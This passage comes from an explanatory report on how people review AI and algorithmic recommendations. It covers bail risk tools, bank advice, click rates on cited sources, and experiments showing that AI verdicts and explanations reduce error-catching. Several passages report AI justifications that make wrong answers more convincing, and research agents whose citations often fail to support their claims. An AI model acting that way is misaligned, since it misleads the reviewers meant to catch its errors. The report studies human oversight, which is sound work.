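How much defendants gained is also uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory, close to Albright's estimate. But a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. The two findings may differ partly because some people released without money bail would otherwise have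 paid it and gone home.

### Why following is easier

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation but not for following it. The requirement was light, and they rejected the advice often. A heavier requirement could make rejections much less common. Suppose our benefits officer can approve a recommendation with one click but has to spend 15 minutes writing a justification to reject it. If approving a wrong recommendation would lead to 60 minutes of rework, an officer who cares only about their own time would reject it only if the chance of error were above 25% (15 ÷ 60). If the justification took one minute, the cut-off would be below 2%.

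Requiring extra paperwork to reject a recommendation only makes officers less willing to reject, so they reject fewer recommendations, both right and wrong. A manager who sees the rejection rate fall might conclude that the system has improved.

Overriding software can also take more effort than accepting its output, even when nobody has to justify the override. In Spain, the software's risk level stands unless an officer changes it, and raising it commits the police to spending more of their limited resources on protection. A Utah judge has to enter a decision whether or not a recommendation appears, so no decision takes effect by default. This difference may be one reason Utah's override rate was ten times Spain's, although the officials, tools and decisions differ in many other ways.

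Officials can also expect less blame for following a recommendation than for going against it. Albright mentions New York judges who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant given low bail later committed a killing, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

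Elections provide more systematic evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct rates barely changed. This looks more like judges avoiding releases that an opponent could use against them than judges using the algorithm better under scrutiny, which should have reduced misconduct. A change in public mood before the election could also have made them harsher.

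Being able to blame a recommendation isn't always harmful. Judges have a reason to be too harsh, because people can see the mistake when someone they release commits a crime, but not when they jail someone who would have behaved well. Kentucky's recommendation may have offset that incentive. But when an advisory system relies on a reviewer to catch its errors, a reviewer who can blame the recommendation faces fewer consequences for approving an error and has less incentive to look for one.

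### The banker's final say

Most of the evidence on deployed systems comes from government, but *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) covers a commercial case. One of Germany's largest savings banks was considering offering customers a new kind of investment in personal loans. A machine-learning model produced advice on the loans, and bankers saw that advice and made the final decision on what the bank would recommend.

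The bankers changed the kind of advice that customers would receive, but on average it was no worse than the model's. Giving them the final say therefore did no overall harm, despite the worry that people would override good advice. This doesn't show that the bankers caught the model's errors, because harmful changes could have cancelled out useful ones.

In the second stage, the researchers gave customers in the bank's branches money to invest. After the customers had made their own choices, the researchers randomly assigned each one advice from the model alone, advice from a banker working with the model, or advice labelled as coming from a human adviser. The advice labelled as human was the same joint advice, with the AI's role left off the label.

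Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the model's, especially for riskier loans, and earned more as a result. They followed it about as closely when the label mentioned only a human. Yang and colleagues conclude that customers weren't responding to the idea that a banker and an AI make a better team. A follow-up online experiment suggested that a person's involvement increased emotional trust in the advice, and found no sign that people followed the advice because they thought it was better.

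Here the extra trust helped because the advice was good enough to follow. The same trust would have cost customers money if the model had been wrong and the banker had approved its advice without checking. Customers can't tell the two situations apart, because a banker has the final say in both.

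## Do people open the sources they are given?

The bank's customers had to trust that the banker's advice was sound. A citation lets people check a doubtful claim themselves, but only if they read the source. Unless the interface prints the passage beside the claim, they have to hover over the reference or click on it, and software can record both actions.

### One click in a hundred visits

Most of these records come from members of the public searching the web. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reconstructed ChatGPT sessions from ten months of desktop browsing by US households. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes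 a UK survey by the polling company Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers, which asked people what they would do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) was a much smaller study that recorded the mouse movements of 12 undergraduates who used nine chat assistants.

Their percentages are hard to compare because each has a different denominator.

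| Source | Percentage of what | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary | Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions, with or without a web search | Visited at least one outside site from ChatGPT | 5.4% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users | Said they would click on at least one media link in an answer | 26% |
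| Reeves | Users of Google search with an AI summary | Said the same | 34% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Not stated | Hovered over references in ChatGPT | About 22% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Not stated | Clicked on references in ChatGPT | About 12% |

For the Google figure, a click counted if the next page a person visited was one of the first three links in the summary. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 88% of summaries cited at least three sources, so the rate per link was about a third of 1%. The researchers may have missed some clicks because they reran the searches in April to identify each summary's links, and some summaries may have changed by then.

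People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15%. Google shows summaries more often for questions and long queries, which could explain part of the gap, but it remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for such differences. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 people, using a browser extension to hide the summaries from some of them. For searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. Hiding the summaries made no detectable difference to how satisfied people were with their searches.

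People who don't open sources aren't necessarily careless. Someone who looks up a film's running time loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong, so checking the source may not be worth even a quick click.

The ChatGPT figure is hard to interpret because some sessions involve no web search and offer no sources to open. Even so, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visits from it to outside sites during the ten months.

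The Ipsos figures are much higher, but they describe people's intentions, and the survey's sponsor represents publishers who want more clicks. They are also percentages of people, whereas Pew's 1% is a percentage of visits. Someone who clicks once in 50 visits might sincerely say they would click. Reeves also reports that about a third of users feel no need to click when they completely distrust the source, and about a third when they completely trust it. A well-known name beside a claim may therefore satisfy people without their reading anything from that source.

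People say that they check AI answers fairly often. *When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said that they never verified answers, 14 said that they always did, and the other 94.7% said that they sometimes did. Looking for more information online was one of their most common methods, and click counts for cited sources would not include those searches.

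### Judging an answer without opening its sources

The undergraduates' task was closer to a reviewer's, because Ouyang and Narechania asked them to study each answer and judge its accuracy. The questions included why leaves change colour in autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture is more effective against climate change. The researchers didn't mention references in the instructions, so the students decided for themselves whether to use them.

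Hover and click rates were below 25% on all nine systems, and ChatGPT's were the highest. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

The 12% could be a share of references or of answers, and the difference is large. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one source per answer, which could be a sensible spot check. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of the answers, they judged about seven answers in eight without opening a source. The sample was also tiny, the systems date from mid-2025, and a student can read a reference without moving the mouse over it.

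Little other research helps settle the question. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI systems, most of which gave some false answers. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked it. Blanchard and colleagues warn against measuring satisfaction instead, because people can enjoy a system that leads them to worse decisions.

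### Citations as a reason to trust

A citation might discourage checking by making a claim look safer, as in the earlier example of the benefits officer who stopped opening passages. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations reassure people. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search based on the answer, while others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

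Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations increased trust. Adding citations raised trust ratings by 0.39 points and making them random lowered ratings by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 that could easily be due to chance. Both estimates are also less certain than they appear, because the analysis treats 3,040 ratings from only 303 people as independent.

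The experiment's design is better evidence for the same conclusion. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over the number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the other 90%, they couldn't tell a relevant citation from a random one, so any reassurance came from the number itself.

Ding and colleagues counted this mouse movement as checking, although it showed only an address and not the source's contents. By that generous standard, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. People who checked more reported less trust in the answers.

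That result is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the citations but participants chose when to check them. Ding and colleagues interpret it to mean that people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it. Checking may also have caused the doubt, for example when the address belonged to an unrelated website. Or difficult questions may have led people to check more and trust the answers less.

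After participants checked a citation, their trust in later answers didn't change noticeably, even if the citation was random. This slightly favours the first explanation. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to check citations and compare them with the rest.

Warren and colleagues tested the reassuring effect of sources in a larger experiment, published in October 2026. They showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw source icons below the answer, some saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Nobody could open a source, because the conversation was a picture.

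On average, people rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.63. One of the wrong answers gave five times the usual starting dose of the drug. People gave the highest accuracy ratings to answers with source icons alone, but no two formats differed significantly. The formats had small effects on initial trust, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

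The researchers assigned signs of high or low confidence to answers without regard to correctness. These signs changed the accuracy ratings by about 0.15 points, as much as whether the answer was correct. In separate interviews with eight AI users, one took a high-confidence label to mean the system had already checked its answer. Another said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

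Both experiments suggest that the reassurance is small on average. Neither shows how much checking that reassurance prevents, because Warren and colleagues gave participants nothing to open, and Ding and colleagues measured only whether people looked at an address.

### Four ways to show a source

In He and Liu's *Seeing to Think* (2026), 372 people used an AI research assistant to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four layouts, which all offered the same title, website and text snippet for each source. The table shows averages per person for the whole session.

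| Layout | Where the details appeared | Times the mouse passed over a source card | Times a person opened a source | Time spent reading sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over the citation | 6 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Below the answer | 26 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the matching text | 33 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

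People opened the most sources in the collapsible list, which hid the details behind a button. This may be because the other layouts made the snippet easier to see, which left less reason to open the source. The sidebar got the most hovers, but its cards were always on the screen, so the mouse could pass over them by accident. An organisation's choice between these two layouts would therefore depend on whether it counted hovers or clicks, and neither count shows whether people compared a claim with its source.

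The layouts had no detectable effect on trust, but they did seem to affect the essays, which an AI model scored for critical thinking. When the assistant's answers included few citations, the sidebar group scored worse than the collapsible-list group, possibly because the extra column divided their attention. The sidebar group's relative scores improved as the number of citations increased.

These people had more reason than most to look at sources, because they had watched a video about how to use their layout and had to cite at least four sources to finish the task. But the hover-card group cited an average of 5.4 sources per essay and opened a source only 1.2 times. They must have cited most of their sources without opening them, having read at most the snippet.

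An office may want its reviewers to give sources for their decisions, but a reviewer can list three medical letters under a refusal without having read any of them.

Clicks are an even weaker measure of source checking when a system prints the full passage beside each claim. A reviewer who compares every claim with its passage and one who ignores the passages would both record no clicks.

### Researchers who check later

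Academic researchers check facts as part of their job, and their reputations suffer if they publish mistakes. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers using AI tools for their own research. Each worked for half an hour and explained their thinking aloud. They learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

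They checked selectively. When they wanted literature on a topic, they followed the links or cross-checked with search engines, because they generally distrusted the AI's answers. When they wanted to learn about a subject, they often accepted the answer for the time being. Several postponed checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis. Six noticed errors and ignored them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but decided it didn't matter for the task.

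The value participants placed on checking an answer depended on how they planned to use it. They cared most about accuracy when the information was central to their work or would appear under their name.

References had opposite effects on different people. One participant was reassured by a list in academic format ("I like the look of that"), while another remembered references to papers that didn't exist. A successful check could also make people less careful. One participant confirmed that a quotation was in the source and then didn't check the next two.

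Checking sources was often laborious. Participants searched papers for the AI's wording and found nothing because the AI had paraphrased. Some links led to missing or unrelated pages. Citing the specific passage would save much of this work, at least when the citation points to the right place.

Postponing a check is reasonable for researchers who will return to the claim before they publish, although half-hour sessions are too short to show whether they do. The benefits officer can't postpone it, because a refusal takes effect when the officer approves it. If officers behave like these researchers, having to sign the decision should encourage them to check. But the researchers chose their own questions and had no queue of cases to clear, so officers may be less likely to check than they were.

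### Applying the figures to professional reviewers

None of these studies observed professionals who had to approve an AI's output and answer for its errors. The web searchers wanted information for themselves, and the experiments' participants faced no consequences if they trusted a wrong answer. The academics come closest, but there were only 16 of them, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues don't report how often these academics opened sources. Blanchard and colleagues similarly found that data on AI advisers deployed by organisations are rare.

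A benefits office therefore can't use 1%, 5.4% or 12% to predict how often its officers will open a passage. Officers have more to lose from an error than someone checking a film's running time, so they may look more often. But they also see hundreds of similar claims under time pressure, and may look less often as the work becomes routine. The evidence shows only that the office can't assume officers check sources just because the system provides them.

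The effect of a low opening rate also depends on which sources the officer opens. Suppose an officer reviews 400 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and each output cites one passage. If the officer opens 12% of the passages at random, they can expect to see the passages for only two or three of the errors.

An officer who opens the passages behind the most suspicious claims should do better, but only if wrong claims look more suspicious than correct ones. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy ratings of right and wrong answers differed by only 0.16 standard deviations (a d′ of about 0.16). At that d′, an officer who opened the passages behind the 48 most suspicious claims would reach about three of the errors, compared with 11 or 12 at a d′ of 1.5.

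## When reviewers read the cited passages, do they catch more errors?

An officer who opens a cited passage still has to notice when it contradicts the claim. To test that, researchers need outputs with known errors and people who look at the supporting material. An experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had both, and compared retrieved passages with the full document and with an AI-written explanation.

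### Three kinds of support for the same answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the US to check tables of facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each table had five entries: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. The AI's original answers were all accurate, so the researchers prompted it for plausible wrong ones, such as drones with thermal cameras where the scientists had used motion-activated cameras, and edited these to match the right answers in format and detail.

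A button beside each entry opened the support, which differed between three groups of 54 people. The first group got the whole article as a searchable PDF. The second got only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the entry. The third got only an explanation, which the instructions described as coming from a different AI that would check the answer, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer. When the answer was wrong, the AI sometimes explained why instead of justifying it.

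The first three rows of the table give the experiment's averages. The catch rates and false rejection rates are estimates derived from those averages.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI-written explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
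| Catch rate (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| False rejection rate (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

To see where the derived rates come from, let A be the share of answers that people accepted and R the share they judged correctly. Let g be the share of right answers they accepted and m the share of wrong answers they accepted. Since 70% of the answers were right,

A = 0.7g + 0.3m

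R = 0.7g + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes g and leaves

m = ((A − R) ÷ 0.3 + 1) ÷ 2

For the explanation group, A − R is 0.057, so m is about 0.6 and the catch rate is about 40%.

Irons and colleagues chart accuracy on wrong answers without giving the values in their text, but their statistical tests are consistent with the derived rates. On wrong answers, the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group. If the gaps were 33 and 40 percentage points, one standard deviation would be about 23 to 28 points, which is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

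### How similar accuracy hides the missed errors

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, because the explanations made people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. At these rates, people with explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one right answer out of every 100 answers. People with passages would accept about 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones. That is 19 mistakes compared with 17, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would see little difference.

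Accuracy becomes even more misleading when errors are rare. Suppose the same rates held for 400 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

| Support | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 380) | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 15 | 35 | 90% |
| Three passages | 16 | 60 | 84% |
| AI-written explanation | 8 | 7 | 95% |

Reviewers given the explanations would now have the highest accuracy while missing 12 of the 20 errors. Someone who approved everything without reading would also be 95% accurate.

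The derived rates make passages look less useful than the catch rate alone does. Using these rates, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations, so all three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They differed in the threshold k, which was about 0.4 for the full article, 0.1 for passages and 1.2 for explanations. People with explanations needed much more evidence of error before they rejected an answer.

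In the batch of 400, replacing explanations with passages catches 8 more errors and adds 53 false rejections. Passages are therefore the better choice if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a false rejection, as it probably does when the error leaves a disabled person without income. Compared with the full article, passages mainly save time, about 13 seconds per answer.

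The explanation group's d′ may also partly reflect the AI's judgments. If the AI had objected to about 40% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, people who adopted its verdict would have produced the same rates. They would have appeared as skilled as the people who read the article, without judging any answers themselves.

### People who didn't look, and answers that summarise

Irons and colleagues dropped an article from the analysis if a participant never opened the PDF, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five entries, or finished the article in under 30 seconds. They replaced participants who lost two or more articles this way. These rules make the comparison between formats cleaner, but because they exclude cases in which people didn't use the support, the experiment can't show whether people look at it.

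The 81% catch rate therefore applies to people who open nearly every passage. An officer who opened the passages for a random half of the outputs and approved the rest unread would catch about 40% of the errors, which is no better than the people with explanations did.

The advantage of passages also seems to depend on the kind of answer. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers (the location and the technology) from lists and summaries (the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions). For simple answers, the type of support made no detectable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They also appeared more accurate than people with passages, though that difference was not statistically significant (p = .08).

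People given passages rejected more of the lists and summaries than people given the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that the group with passages may have preferred to reject answers that the paragraphs neither confirmed nor ruled out. An article may mention threats to a bird in several places, so three paragraphs may not be enough to confirm a list of those threats. The benefits officer would face the same difficulty. One passage can confirm that a doctor wrote "200 metres", but a claim that the file shows no deterioration since last year depends on every letter in it.

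The participants were members of the public who spent about 17 minutes on the task. Professionals who care about the data might be less willing to accept an explanation. The errors were also unusually common, and the researchers had invented them. A model's own errors, such as dropping a qualification from a sentence, could be harder to spot in any format.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

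Unlike CSIRO's passages, its explanations included a verdict and left out the source text. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated these two differences by showing different parts of the same AI output to different people. They asked participants to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. Participants could search the web themselves.

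The AI assistant was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its confidence score was the share of its repeated attempts that reached the same verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people without help.

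The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its accuracy on them was only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of about 72 people. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows three of the groups.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
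| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (derived) |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, since people who judged the sentence correctly had disagreed with the AI. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences and wrong on 39.5%, and (0.605 × 86) + (0.395 × 45) = 69.8.

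Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts improved accuracy more when the AI was right, but people then missed more than half of the AI's errors. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so most of the harm was again not visible in overall accuracy.

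In this experiment, evidence seems to have improved people's judgment as well as making them more willing to disagree. The d′ calculated from the table rises from about 0.9 without help to 1.2 with evidence, and is about 1.0 when the verdict is added. The result may differ from CSIRO's because CSIRO's comparison group already had the article containing the answer, while DeepMind's had to find its own sources on the web.

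Results from the other groups help show which information caused the harm. On sentences the AI got wrong, seeing only its overall verdict did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, but seeing the verdict with a confidence score did. Seeing two complete write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts neither misled people nor helped them. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading. The researchers also repeated the version with reasoning and verdicts, offering to double people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. These people still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

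In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, while the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. If professionals resemble these practised participants, the AI's choice of evidence may add little to what they would find alone, and its verdict may still mislead them.

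These results apply to cases where the AI's confidence is low. The AI's verdict is more useful when its confidence is high and it is nearly always right. Jain and colleagues got their best results by using the AI's verdict for those sentences and people's verdicts for the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time when people saw quoted evidence, compared with 89.3% when they worked unaided. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

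### Links beside a chatbot's answer

Neither experiment tested ordinary links, which open a whole page and leave people to find the relevant part. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no style questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search the web.

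| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made people agree more when Theta was right and less when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement in the catch rate.

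The catch rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones, so people with only Theta's answer did worse than chance. The figures are useful for comparing formats, but a reviewer with some knowledge of the subject should do better with every format.

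Most people never opened a link. When people opened a link beside a wrong answer, they caught the error 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they left the links closed and 19.5% when the answer had no links. People who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so opening them may not account for the whole difference. Even after opening a link, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were generally accurate and relevant.

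In three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, the details contradicted the conclusion. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when a wrong explanation was consistent. Because only three questions had such explanations, some of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

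### Finding information and making the decision

Irons and colleagues explain their result with a distinction from older research on automation, between software that helps people acquire information and software that helps them decide. Help with acquiring information often improves performance, but when software helps people decide, they become less engaged and know less about the case, so they are less able to notice an error or recover from it.

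A retrieved passage shortens the benefits officer's search through the medical file, but the officer must still compare the doctor's words with the claim. An explanation that the file supports a refusal gives the officer the result of that comparison. An officer who accepts it may spend just as long reading without forming their own judgment of the evidence.

The DeepMind results fit this account well, since the most useful display kept the AI's research and removed its conclusions. The earlier innovation-screening experiment fits too, since written reasons increased agreement with the AI but didn't improve decisions. Neither experiment measured engagement directly. Irons and colleagues found that people shown explanations trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than people shown the full article (4.1) or passages (4.3). Trust may have led them to accept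 more answers, or they may have concluded that the AI was good because they had accepted so many.

Explanations may also fail because they contain too little that a reviewer could use to challenge the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's written justification lets a reader tell whether its answer is right. More accurate models' justifications were no better by this measure, and often worse. Training a model on people's preferences seemed to make its wrong answers more convincing. When one model answered school mathematics questions, raters who read its justifications caught 72% of previously overlooked errors before this training and 60% after it.

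Rewording the justifications or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence didn't help. Adding information from outside the justification, such as the results of a separate fact-check, did. Most of the raters were AI models. In a small test, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference too small to show harm. But the work suggests why a passage from the file can expose an error that a better-written explanation would not.

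Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found in an experiment with 80 people that participants relied too much on AI explanations when the explanations were wrong. Newer models haven't removed the problem. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Some people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with a short reason for each. Others saw the task broken into parts. On the data set where the researchers counted these parts, Google's Gemini had already filled in most of them.

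The table shows the accuracy of a vote among three people.

| Type of help | All items | Items the model alone got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Parts of the task filled in by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, as in the CSIRO experiment, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Listing alternative answers didn't prevent this. In the conversations about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they must have found the wrong ones more convincing.

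Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect. On some tasks, the model that helped people also lacked web search, while the comparison model had it. But an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to hard questions, with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when they were wrong.

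In one experiment where the evidence was close at hand, explanations did not significantly change how often people used an AI's wrong verdicts. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, with an AI's verdict and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. For each claim, people decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 36% of the time with no explanation, 39% when the AI explained its verdict, and 32% when it explained what made it more or less certain.

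People could check these explanations against the documents, which CSIRO's participants could not do. Several took a mismatch between an explanation and a document as a sign that the AI was wrong. But the groups were small and each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the results don't rule out modest harm.

The explanations did reduce how much people read. Warren and colleagues found that 83% of people who saw no explanation opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. An office that puts an explanation beside the passages should therefore expect its officers to read fewer of them and to miss whatever the explanation leaves out.

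## How often do the citations support the claim, and what can they not show?

Even an officer who reads every cited passage can catch only the errors that those passages reveal. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist.

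### Two ways to score an answer

Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

| Claims | Citations | Citations that support their claim | Claims fully supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 with one sound citation each | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 with two irrelevant citations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 with no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
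| Total: 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Recall is 60% (6 of 10 claims) and precision is 75% (6 of 8 citations). If the system dropped the two irrelevant citations, precision would rise to 100%, but the officer would still have to check four claims without a supporting citation. An answer can therefore have high precision even when many of its claims are unsupported.

Both measures concern support and not truth, so an unsupported claim may still be correct.

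### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Many recent tests cover research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
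| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These citations nearly always link to a working page about the right subject, so a quick glance won't reveal the problem. The last column is close to citation precision but may understate it, because a language model judged the citations and marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and it judged each source separately even if a claim drew on two.

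Citations became less reliable as the agents searched more. With a limit of 10 tool calls, such as web searches, the cited pages supported 46% of GPT-5.4's claims and 74% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public systems on 303 questions in August 2025 and found a similar range. Precision was 79% for GPT-5 Deep Research, 72% for YouChat's research mode, 62% for Copilot Think Deeper, 58% for Perplexity's research mode and 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The paper gives both 50% and 40% for Gemini's research mode. GPT-5 also judged whether the citations supported the claims, and its verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). Bias towards its own work can't fully explain the ranking, since GPT-5 came both first and last.

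For GPT-5 Deep Research, 12.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source, which limits recall to about 87.5%. The unsupported share was much higher for the other research modes, at 54% to 98%. Perplexity's 98% is hard to reconcile with its precision of 58%.

In an earlier audit by the same team, *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 experts question Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat, partly about their own fields. All 21 complained of sources that didn't support the statement or that the system had misread. One recognised a statement as true but couldn't find it in the cited source. The audit, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, gives no accuracy rate.

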